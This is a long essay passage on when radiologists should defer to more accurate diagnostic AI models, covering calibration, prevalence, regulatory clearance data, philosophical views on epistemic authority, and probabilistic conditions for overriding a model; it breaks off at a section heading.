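# When to defer to an algorithm that is more accurate on average: calibration, domain familiarity and the radiologist

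## The radiologist's question and the terms it needs

Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images and report what they show. Since about 2016, many have worked with software that analyzes the same images. The software uses a model trained on large collections of past scans to mark suspicious spots or give a probability of disease. When the radiologist and the model disagree, the radiologist has to decide whether to defer to it. Deference means adopting a model's verdict or probability in place of the one the expert would have reached alone. An override is a decision to go against the model's recommendation after seeing it.

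A radiologist reads a chest CT as normal. A model marks a nodule on the same scan, a small round spot in the lung that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. She knows that the model has done better on past scans than radiologists do on average, and she has to decide whether to change her report. Such models exist. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, a chest X-ray model was more accurate than most of them.

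A tool's better average record does not by itself settle whether a radiologist should defer to it on a particular scan. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT, when radiologists find 90%. He pointed out that the radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the tool misses, because the two fail on different scans. Both percentages cover only real nodules, so they don't measure false alarms. A tool that marked every spot on every scan would find 100% of nodules, but its marks would not help a radiologist decide whether a disputed scan shows one.

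### Belief, action and policy

"Should she follow the model?" runs together three questions, and the answers can differ.

When the question is what the radiologist should believe, the answer is the probability that a nodule is present, given both readings and whatever else she knows. She may have a good deal of private information, meaning information the model lacks, such as the patient's history or an old scan from another hospital.

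Whether she should order a follow-up scan depends on the probability that the nodule is there and on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be that probability, L the harm of missing a nodule, and C the harm of a needless scan. Leaving the patient alone has an expected harm of p × L, and following up has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C, so she should follow up whenever p is greater than C / (C + L). If a missed nodule is 19 times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 10% should then order the scan, even though she thinks the model is very probably wrong. If the follow-up is a needle biopsy instead, C is larger, so the threshold is higher and 10% may not be enough. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), a paper on appendicitis in children, similarly distinguishes whether a probability matches the observed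 frequency from the cut-off at which doctors order imaging or operate.

Her department needs a rule that works for scans nobody has taken yet, and for tired and new radiologists as well as the best. It might tell its staff to always follow the model, or to send every disagreement to a colleague. If it lets each radiologist override the model when she feels certain, the rule is only as good as that feeling, which the department is better placed to check than she is. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that when a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool with 95% accuracy, she goes and talks to that radiologist. About five of those 100 results are wrong, so the radiologist has accepted at least four wrong ones.

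### What a good record consists of

Any record of accuracy depends on a reference standard, which is whatever a study counts as the right answer. For a suspicious mass on a mammogram, it may be a biopsy result or some years of follow-up without a cancer. For a nodule on CT, it may be the opinion of a panel of radiologists, in which case a model "beats" radiologists if it agrees with the panel more often than individual radiologists do. If the panel shares a blind spot with the radiologists being tested, the comparison will not reveal it.

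Once the reference standard is fixed, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader, human or software, calls positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader calls negative. Langlotz's 95% and 90% are sensitivities. The radiologist can't answer her question directly from either measure, because both are calculated for patients whose disease status is known, and she is trying to find out whether her patient is ill. She needs to know what proportion of the scans that the model marks are abnormal. That depends on how common the disease is among the patients being scanned.

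Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients have the scan. If 5% of them are ill, that makes 50 ill patients, of whom the model marks 45, and 950 healthy ones, of whom it marks 95. A positive result is then right in 45 cases out of 140. Among patients of whom 20% are ill, the same model does far better:

| Of 1,000 patients | 5% ill | 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and marked positive | 45 | 180 |
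| Healthy and marked positive | 95 | 80 |
| Positive results that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

In general, with prevalence q, a positive result is right with probability (sensitivity × q) / (sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)). The software is the same in both columns, but a radiologist who dismisses most of the model's marks may be doing her job well in the first hospital and missing disease in the second. Even this comparison somewhat favors the model, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. Often they don't. For example, sensitivity can be higher at a clinic that sees advanced disease, which is easier to spot.

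Many models produce a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Some disagreements between radiologist and model result from where the cut-off is set. For example, a radiologist may see a faint spot and judge it too slight to report, while the model flags it because the manufacturer set a low cut-off.

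Researchers use the AUC to compare models without fixing a cut-off. It is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives a more intuitive definition. If every patient with the disease is paired with every patient without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If a nodule model has an AUC of 0.84, a randomly chosen scan with a nodule has an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. The AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones.

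### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the chest X-rays to which it gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20% show pneumonia. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a programming error halves every probability from a perfectly calibrated pneumonia model. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either. But 20% of the patients to whom the model now gives a 10% chance have pneumonia, and a hospital that treats only patients above 15% will send them home.

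Something like this happens with real models, even when nobody has made a mistake. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models that estimate the probability of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually of the leg. Their AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. Two of the models were well calibrated over the whole range, and a third slightly underestimated the higher risks. Of the other two, one clearly overestimated the risk in parts of the range and the other underestimated it. These two also had the lowest AUCs, but only by two or three hundredths. A patient's estimated risk could therefore depend on which model the hospital used, even though the AUCs would have given little reason to prefer one to another.

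*Multi-sequence magnetic resonance imaging radiomics integrated with clinical features* (2026) presents a model that predicts from MRI scans whether cervical cancer has spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The paper reports strong discrimination but says the model's probabilities need further work before doctors base risk thresholds on them. The reported calibration intercept is 0.463 and the slope is 0.828, where perfect calibration would give 0 and 1. On those figures, patients to whom the model gave a 20% chance of spread had a chance closer to 30%.

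One cause of miscalibration is that normal images usually far outnumber abnormal ones in the training data. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance* (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2022), a study of chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, describes how this imbalance biases a model's probabilities towards the larger class. Recalibration can correct much of this bias, but only if someone has checked for it. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report that systematic reviews have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. A radiologist may therefore know her model's AUC without knowing whether about 20% of the images it scores at 20% are abnormal. This hardly matters for ranking a worklist, but it matters a great deal for the threshold calculation above, which uses p directly.

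### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A tool's accuracy can also differ between kinds of case, which an average doesn't show. Kottler's example is a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans when the patient moved in the scanner, whatever its overall accuracy. A radiologist who can see motion blur on a scan has a reason to trust the tool less on that scan than its published average would suggest.

Domain familiarity covers both how closely a case resembles those used to train and test the model and how much experience the expert has with that kind of case. A case can be familiar in one sense but not the other. The company a2z Radiology AI (2026) sells software for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that US regulators have cleared for patients aged 22 and older. A specialist in children's imaging has experience with scans of nine-year-olds, but those patients are outside the software's clearance. If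 an adult has a rare but well-documented emergency, the case may resemble the software's training data but be unfamiliar to the general radiologist on the night shift. The unfamiliarity of a case is therefore a reason for or against deference only once we know whether it is unfamiliar to the model or to the expert.

A difference that affects a whole hospital and not just the odd scan is called distribution shift. The patients, equipment or practice differ from those for which developers built the model. The move from 20% ill to 5% ill in the table is a simple case. If the model's probabilities were right in the first population and nobody adjusts them, they will be too high in the second. Discrimination can change too. *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that a model's measured performance may change between samples either because the mix of patients differs or because the model itself is less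 valid in the new sample. Performance can also rise in a new sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays* (2023) tested a model that looks for opacities in both lungs, a sign of acute respiratory distress syndrome, on an outside collection in which such opacities were much more common. The AUC was higher there, at 0.836, and the paper suggests that the different mix of patients could explain the increase.

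### How models enter the work, and how many there are

So far the model has been an adviser whose marks appear beside the image. The lung software described in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, works this way. It marks nodules between 4 and 30 mm and describes their texture and size, and the physician decides. In other arrangements, disagreement between the model and the physician arises elsewhere or not at all.

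A model can sort cases. The a2z software flags suspected positives so that they move up the queue, and specialists still read the full images. When the software misses a case, the main harm is delay, at least if radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they would without the software.

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a model can replace the second. The remaining radiologist may never have to settle a disagreement with the model, because the programme's rules determine who does.

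The model can also decide alone, as LumineticsCore does when it checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. US regulators authorised it in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. No expert reads the image before the system gives its result, so the clinic decides to defer when it installs the system, before testing any patients.

Regulators have begun to rank devices on such a scale. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's two axes. One runs from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, and the other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be.

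According to Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, no generative device had FDA authorisation by September 2026. The agency listed 1,614 other AI devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found an average of two authorisations a year up to 2015 and 331 in 2025. They count new versions of a product that received their own authorisation as new entries, so the number of distinct products is smaller.

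Clearance is weak evidence that following a device helps patients. All but 61 of the 1,614 devices came through the 510(k) route, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko says companies do this without new clinical trials. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every device cleared up to early December 2025. He found a registered prospective trial for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three. His search would have missed unpublished trials in other registries, but hardly enough of them to change the conclusion. When a vendor tells the radiologist that the model has the better record, she should ask whether that record comes from stored scans or from patients whose care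 depended on the model.

Clearance does not show that a tool is in use, either. The United Kingdom has good figures on use because every radiology department answered the survey that the Royal College of Radiologists reported in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2026). In the 2025 data, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help radiologists identify features on scans. American evidence is thinner. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* (2026) covers a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, of whom about 47% had adopted cancer-detection AI. Of the users, 34.7% said it had reduced the share of women they call back for more tests, whereas 59.3% of non-users expected that it would. The researchers concluded that radiologists still rely on their own judgement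 to characterise what they find and use the software mainly to support their decisions.

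## Philosophical arguments for and against replacing one's own judgement

A radiologist who accepts that the model reads scans better than she does still has to decide whether to set her own reading aside and report what the model found, or to treat the model's mark as one more piece of evidence and weigh it against what she saw. Philosophers have argued over this choice for more than a decade, mostly with human experts in mind. Defenders of preemption hold that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view hold that one should weigh it as a strong reason alongside all the others.

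### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of political authority. In his 1986 example, an investor has to decide whether to sell some shares. All she knows about a financial expert is that the expert gets such decisions right more often than she does. Raz concluded that she should follow the expert's advice and give her own opinion no weight. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) defends the same conclusion about beliefs. She argues that someone's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the question out myself. The authority need not be a person, and one of Zagzebski's examples is a GPS system.

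For the radiologist, the argument has four steps:

1. On scans of this kind, the model is right more often than she is.
2. She cannot tell on which scans she is right and the model wrong.
3. If she weighs her reading against the model's, she will sometimes go against the model, and on those scans she will be wrong more often than it is.
4. Her accuracy will therefore be lower than if she had followed the model every time.

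Suppose that out of 100 scans, the model is right on 90 and the radiologist is right on 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 72 scans and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the model is right 18 times and she is right 8 times. She makes 10 mistakes if she always follows the model, and about 15 if she keeps her own reading in a random half of the disagreements. Fifteen is fewer than the 20 she would make alone, so weighing the model's reading against her own can look like a success if we compare it only with working unaided.

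Raz stipulates that the investor knows nothing about the expert except that she has a better record, but a radiologist often knows more. She may know that the patient moved in the scanner, or that an old scan shows the same spot. If she can identify disagreements in which she is right more often than not, overriding the model only in those cases will make her more accurate than the model. Probability theory gives a numerical test for when she can do this. The track-record argument applies to people who can't tell their good overrides from their bad ones, and experiments are needed to find out whether radiologists can.

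Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, finds a different gap. The investor can only sell or not sell, but a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. In the example above, a radiologist who believed the shared verdict when she and the model agreed, and otherwise suspended judgement, would hold 2 false beliefs in 74, compared with the model's 10 in 100. She would have no view on the other 26 scans. But if she wants to avoid false beliefs as well as gain true ones, following the model every time isn't obviously her best policy.

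Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgement, and that one should then do the same. This helps less than it seems to, because a model that returned "inconclusive" on hard scans would make fewer mistakes on the rest, but still without access to the radiologist's reading. Her disagreement would therefore still be information about the scans on which the model did give a verdict. Zagzebski also says that how often to withhold belief depends on how much one minds believing a falsehood compared with missing a truth, which is close to Keren's view.

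Keren adds in a footnote that even in the case of the shares, Raz's argument works only if selling wrongly and keeping wrongly are about equally bad. In radiology, the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally bad, so a radiologist may be right to order a follow-up scan for a nodule she thinks unlikely. The track-record argument leaves this out because it only counts mistakes.

A source may have a better record than one's own and still have a poor one. Keren imagines Al, who is ignorant of some subject and knows that a student called Sue is slightly less likely than he is to be wrong about it, though still very likely to be. Al has no better method than asking Sue, but he isn't justified in believing her. Zagzebski had already conceded that her condition needs some qualification of this sort. To decide whether to believe a model, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the model is right,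 as well as whether it beats the hospital's radiologists.

Keren nevertheless accepts preemption, on other grounds. If we advise someone to take a scientist's word, we cannot then blame that person for failing to weigh the evidence. Similarly, parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to put cameras around the house. I think these examples correctly describe what deferring is, but not when to do it. Keren says that before deferring, we need grounds to think that the authority has good reasons of her own, which we then acquire through her word.

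### Preemption with exceptions

Several critics object that preemption discards a person's own reasons. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that this is most troubling when the two parties already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Suppose the radiologist and the model both call a nodule suspicious, and she can point to its irregular edge. Under preemption, she would stop counting the edge as a reason and rely only on the fact that the model marked the nodule. She would understand less and judge her own chances of error less accurately. In the example above, a verdict on which both agree is wrong about 3% of the time, but a radiologist who let the model's verdict replace her own would put the figure at 10%.

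Katherine Dormandy similarly objects that preemption cuts people off from the basis of their own beliefs. Trent Dougherty doubts that people can disregard their own reasons on demand, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs study. Whether people can do this matters less to a hospital than to an individual, because a department can require the model's result to go in the report without asking radiologists to stop believing what they saw.

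Jennifer Lackey, who defends the total evidence view, proposes a policy that looks plainly better than preemption, namely following the authority unless you are sure she is wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel replies with Thomas Grundmann's point that laypeople are often certain and mistaken, and that their certainty may come from knowing too little about the subject. This seems right to me about laypeople, but it doesn't automatically apply to a radiologist with twenty years' experience, whose certainty may or may not be reliable.

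Constantin and Grundmann defend a more careful version of preemption, which Hexsel sets out in terms of probabilities. On this view, when a layperson learns what probability an expert gives to a claim, she has a reason to adopt that probability. The expert's view also screens off the layperson's own evidence from the expert's field, so it would be irrational for her to keep using it. She can still rationally use evidence from outside the field and any evidence that she has reason to believe the expert ignored.

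Their argument is a reductio. If the layperson gives any weight to evidence that the expert has already considered, her probability will differ from the expert's. But she has reason to think that the expert is better at collecting and assessing evidence, and so that the expert's probability is more accurate. It would therefore be irrational for her to adopt a different one. Lackey objects that the layperson could give her evidence some weight and still agree with the expert. Hexsel replies that this is possible for yes-or-no beliefs, but that any weight would shift a probability.

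I find the argument persuasive for a patient listening to a radiologist, but much weaker for a radiologist looking at a model's output. It assumes that the other party is better at both collecting and assessing evidence. Those abilities go together in a human specialist, but software can have one without the other. The model may well assess the pixels better, but it has usually collected less evidence, since nobody gave it the patient's history or the referring doctor's letter. Hexsel's own version of the view applies only where the person deferring is a layperson in the field, which a radiologist is not.

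Lackey also offers the counterexample of an American gynecologist who used his medical standing to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is about to do is standard practice, she says, preemption would require the patient to believe him. Hexsel answers that preemption concerns what an expert really believes, and this man was lying. A patient with grounds to suspect this has no expert opinion to defer to. A radiologist can be in a somewhat similar position, even though software doesn't lie. If the wrong patient's images were loaded, the mark on her screen is not the model's output for her patient, and the model's record is irrelevant.

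### Lange's four grounds

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against preemption in the case of AI. He thinks the standard objections are stronger for AI than for human experts. A record of success may lead users to assume that a system has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts give some warning when a question is beyond their competence, by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange says AI systems do not. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons in favour of an opaque verdict receives no others to replace them.

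The point about hesitation depends on what the model outputs. A probability of 52% shows the radiologist that the result is uncertain, provided somebody has checked the model's calibration, but a circle drawn around a nodule doesn't show how uncertain the result is.

Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, in which the user weighs the system's output together with her own reasons. He turns this into a rule that the user should defer unless any of four grounds applies, in which case she should withhold or revisit her deference. The table compares his grounds with the version of preemption that Constantin and Grundmann defend.

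| Lange's ground for withholding deference | Under preemption with exceptions | An example in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| The case lies outside the system's validated domain | The source has authority only within its domain | A nine-year-old's scan, read by software cleared for patients aged 22 and older |
| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The user no longer has good reason to regard the source as an expert | The software keeps marking blurred vessels as nodules |
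| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | Hexsel's statement of the view has no clause for this | A chest specialist reads the scan as normal |
| The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider | Evidence that the source ignored keeps its weight | An old scan from another hospital shows the same spot, unchanged |

The first, second and fourth grounds have close counterparts in the view that Lange rejects, and the fourth nearly restates a clause of that view. The third is new, but a defender of preemption could accept it fairly easily, because a second authority's verdict is not one of the user's own reasons.

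A real difference between the views appears on a scan where none of the grounds for withholding deference applies. Suppose the patient is an ordinary adult, the software has no known fault, no colleague is available, and the radiologist has only the image that the model also had. She thinks the spot is a blood vessel seen end-on, but the model marks it as a nodule. If Constantin and Grundmann's view extends to experts, she should adopt the model's verdict, because none of their exceptions applies. Lange's rule also requires her to defer. A radiologist who weighed the total evidence would give her own reading some weight, and might settle on a probability of a nodule somewhat below the model's.

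Lange's definition of deference doesn't match his rule. The definition describes a total evidence view, but the rule is, as far as I can see, preemption with exceptions, plus a standing duty to check the system's reliability. Lange might answer that deference in his sense is conditional and never complete. But he would then need to specify how much weight the user's own reading keeps when no exception applies, which his rule leaves out.

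The grounds may still be useful as a checklist, whatever we call the view behind them, though some are easier for a radiologist to apply than others. She can look up the age range for which regulators cleared the software. Recurring errors are harder to identify because one reader sees too few of them to distinguish a pattern from bad luck, so the hospital will have to keep count. If "comparably reliable" is read generously, the third ground could allow so many exceptions that the rule has little effect, since a good radiologist may be comparably reliable herself.

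The fourth is easy to apply to information the model never received, such as the old scan, but hard to apply to anything in the image. The model had the pixels that make the spot look like a vessel, and the radiologist usually can't find out whether they affected its score.

Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. He also argues that his account helps preserve skill, because users must stay alert to the four grounds. Follow-up studies in cancer screening are relevant to this prediction about behaviour.

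### Can a model be an authority?

Some philosophers think the question of preemption doesn't arise for software, because software can't be an authority. Whether it can depends on what authority requires. Lange associates Alvin Goldman with a family of views on which an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Rico Hauswald holds that being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge is enough, and he concludes that there can be artificial epistemic authorities. Lange agrees, because he finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against theories that require beliefs. Someone who shares Goldman's view could instead reject the intuition.

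Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise involves understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They hold that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. This may accurately describe, from the outside, a department that works well with its software. It is less helpful to a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a nodule, because she and the model are both parts of the hybrid.

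*AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) responds to Boisseau's criticism of the analogy between AI and human experts. It argues that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and need not show that AI is an expert. It also suggests that an AI system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *AI in Science* (Žliobaitė, 2026) is closer to the instrument view. It treats AI in science as measuring equipment that learns, and does not credit it with strong agency.

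I don't think the radiologist has to wait for this question to be settled, but comparing the model to an instrument does clarify what justifies believing its output, which calling it an authority can obscure. On Keren's account, an authority passes on good reasons that she has independently of telling us. If a model has no reasons in that sense, the radiologist's justification has to come from evidence about the model, mainly its track record. That record is statistical evidence, and there is no obvious reason the radiologist can't combine it with other evidence, as a doctor combines a blood test with an examination.

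Duede, a philosopher who writes on deep learning in science, argues that neither the general success of deep learning nor a particular model's past performance on data held back from training can justify the belief that the model is reliable. This seems too strong, since medicine relies on past performance all the time. But it is a fair warning against assuming that a model will perform as well on new cases, especially when it moves to a hospital with different patients or scanners.

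### What to do when clinician and model disagree

In medical ethics, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They find it hard to say how much weight the dermatologist should give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its result, but they think deferring would seem reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions. The strength of this reason depends on the quality of those opinions, since a dermatologist who deferred would adopt any blind spot the experts shared.

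Bjerring and Busch hold that a practitioner faced with a superior AI system has an epistemic obligation to align her verdict with the system's. They regard this as a problem because doing so would violate central tenets of patient-centered medicine. They allow that a clinician's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system.

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a rule of disagreement, under which a second physician gives an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think neither could do on equal terms with the software.

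Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise all of these proposals in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A second opinion takes time that an emergency patient may not have, and the second doctor may recommend something different again. They also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. When the clinician and the system are both wrong, their agreement makes her more confident in the mistake. They therefore consider it unwarranted to demand a justification only when the two disagree.

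I think Kempt and Nagel have the stronger argument here, at least for diagnosis. If the radiologist's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, as in the 100 scans above, both are wrong on 2 of the 74 scans where they agree, and one of them is wrong on each of the 26 where they disagree. A department with a limited number of second readers should therefore assign them to the 26 disputed scans. The objection is stronger if the radiologist and the model tend to miss the same things, which a hospital can check by having colleagues reread a sample of the scans on which the two agree.

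Pozzi and colleagues want to replace general rules with attention to why the physician and the system disagree. In their invented case, a 75-year-old comes to the emergency department short of breath, and a CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A hypothetical system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without giving any. The clot is not in dispute. Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard his worries about bleeding, but the system had neither as input. She might choose a short course of treatment, which would take the system's recommendation into account without simply following it.

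The case shows that two readers may agree on a diagnosis but disagree about treatment, where the patient's values count as well as the facts. But PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so the example doesn't show what to do with a system that performs better. A short course also isn't the right treatment just because it lies between the two recommendations. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every disagreement. I agree for treatment decisions. For nodules, though, a department has to give its night staff some instruction, and "consider the source of the disagreement" leaves most of the decision to the radiologist whose judgement is in question.

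### Reliability without an explanation

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a clinician can be justified in believing a system's output without seeing how the system works. As Pozzi and colleagues describe it, the justification comes from indicators of the system's reliability, which anyone can assess from outside the algorithm. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientific conclusions drawn from evidence always carry some risk of error, even when humans do all the work. Requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may therefore hold it to a higher standard than we hold people.

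Alex John London argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because, if those models are less accurate, the preference harms patients' health with no assurance of any benefit in return.

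Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a less accurate model may do patients more good than a more accurate one if doctors can interpret only the less accurate one. They give several reasons, some stronger than others. One is that clinicians may refuse to use opaque systems, in which case the extra accuracy helps nobody. That is a reason for manufacturers to build systems doctors will use, even if the doctors' refusal is unreasonable, but it gives an individual radiologist no reason to distrust the output in front of her.

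Hatherley and colleagues also question whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models often match opaque ones, particularly on structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of laboratory results. They also report that Rudin and Radin found image-recognition studies in which researchers built in interpretability without losing much accuracy. Where this is possible, the hospital should use the interpretable model.

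I think their best reply is that an accurate tool doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because a doctor may misread or ignore a correct output. This also exposes a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Doctors accepted aspirin because of its effects on people who took it, and very few cleared AI devices have evidence of that kind. London's argument supports using an opaque tool that has been shown to help patients, as a drug would be, but accuracy on stored scans doesn't show that.

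Some methods try to explain the output of an accurate but opaque model. A common one highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the model computes, and leave much out. If a radiologist disagrees with a model that rates a breast scan as high risk, learning which region influenced the rating gives her little reason to change her mind. She has probably looked at that region already, and wants to know why it should count as suspicious.

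Still, an explanation could help in a disagreement by showing whether the model's score already reflects the radiologist's reason. Lange's fourth ground and Constantin and Grundmann's exception both depend on this. If a faithful explanation showed that the score had not responded at all to the feature that makes her think of a vessel, she would have grounds to keep giving her own reading some weight. If the score had already fallen because of that feature, lowering it further would count the feature twice. She can't work out from the model's overall reliability, however high, which of these has happened on the scan she is reading.

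## What probability theory says about combining two judgements

Once a radiologist has seen the model's score, her own reading should still count only if it adds information to the score. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of disease to each of a large number of scans, and she finds some of them suspicious and the rest normal. If disease is equally common in both groups, her reading adds nothing and she can defer completely. If disease is more common among the scans she finds suspicious, her reading contains information that the score lacks, even if the model has a much better record than hers.

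### The condition for full deference

Let D mean that disease is present, m the model's probability, and s the radiologist's signal, meaning everything she sees on the scan or knows about the patient. Full deference is correct when

P(D | m, s) = P(D | m) = m

The right-hand equality means that the model is calibrated. The left-hand equality means that learning s doesn't change the probability for anyone who already has m. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, use nearly the same condition to define calibration with respect to a way of grouping cases. A prediction meets their definition if learning which group a case belongs to doesn't change the probability. Full deference requires the model's prediction to meet this condition when cases are grouped by the radiologist's own signals.

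A model's average accuracy doesn't determine whether it meets the condition. An excellent model can fail because the radiologist has an old scan that the model never received, and a mediocre one can pass if her reading is only a noisier version of the model's.

Philosophers have stated similar conditions for human advisers. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988 that treating someone as an expert means adopting her probability on learning it. If I treat a forecaster this way and learn only that she gives rain a 70% probability, my probability for rain becomes 70%. Adam Elga pointed out that this goes wrong when I know something the forecaster doesn't, such as that I have been seeding the clouds. I should then adopt the probability she would give to rain if she learned about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser I treat in this second way a guru.

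Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to an expert: she may have more information than I do, or she may be better at working out what the information supports. If she has all my information and more, I can adopt her probability. If she is only the better analyst, I should give her my information first and then adopt her answer. An imaging model is mostly an analyst in Hall's sense, but a radiologist usually can't give it her information. Software that takes only today's image can't give a probability conditional on an earlier scan, so the radiologist has to estimate how much that scan should change the score.

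Many experts are "modest", meaning they are not certain that they deserve deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that principles like Gaifman's become inconsistent for such experts, and that under the usual fix, a person can count as deferring to someone she regards as an anti-expert. They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions rather than one's own. This is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

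On this definition, a radiologist can defer to a model without believing its numbers. Suppose the model gives half the scans a 90% probability of disease and the other half 10%, when the true rates are 95% and 5%. Without the model, she would give every scan 50%. Whatever cut-off she uses for follow-up, she will do at least as well with the model's numbers as with her own, even though both of the model's numbers are wrong. But the definition only compares the model's opinion with hers, and she could also use both.

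### The override test

When the radiologist and the model disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so each override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If she overrides the model on a share v of all scans and is right on a share r of those, her accuracy is the model's accuracy plus v × (2r − 1). When both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding helps only if she is right in more than half of those cases.

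In the earlier example, the model is 90% accurate, the radiologist is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 260 of 1,000 scans, of which the model is right on 180 (69%) and the radiologist on 80 (31%). If she overrides the model on 40 of these scans and is right on 30, total mistakes fall from 100 to 80. If she overrides it on 100 and is right on 40, they rise to 120. Her 40% success rate in the second case is better than the 31% she would get by overriding at random, but overriding reduces mistakes only if she is right more than half the time.

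The model is right in most disagreements whether or not its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The scans on which only the model is right always outnumber those on which only the radiologist is right by the difference between their accuracies, here 100 in 1,000. If the two are often wrong together, say on 60 scans, they disagree less often, but she is right on only 40 of the 180 scans where they disagree, or 22%. A less accurate reader who overrides the model every time they disagree ends up with her own accuracy, which is lower than the model's.

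When missed cases and false alarms are not equally harmful, the success rate that justifies an override depends on its direction. Suppose a missed case (L) does twice as much harm as a false alarm (C). By the threshold formula C / (C + L), follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one third. A radiologist who orders follow-up against the model's advice therefore needs to find disease in more than a third of those patients. If she cancels follow-up that the model recommended, more than two thirds of those patients must be free of disease. A department that counts both kinds of override in a single tally of successes might reprimand a radiologist whose extra scans were doing more good than harm.

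### How much a finding should move the model's probability

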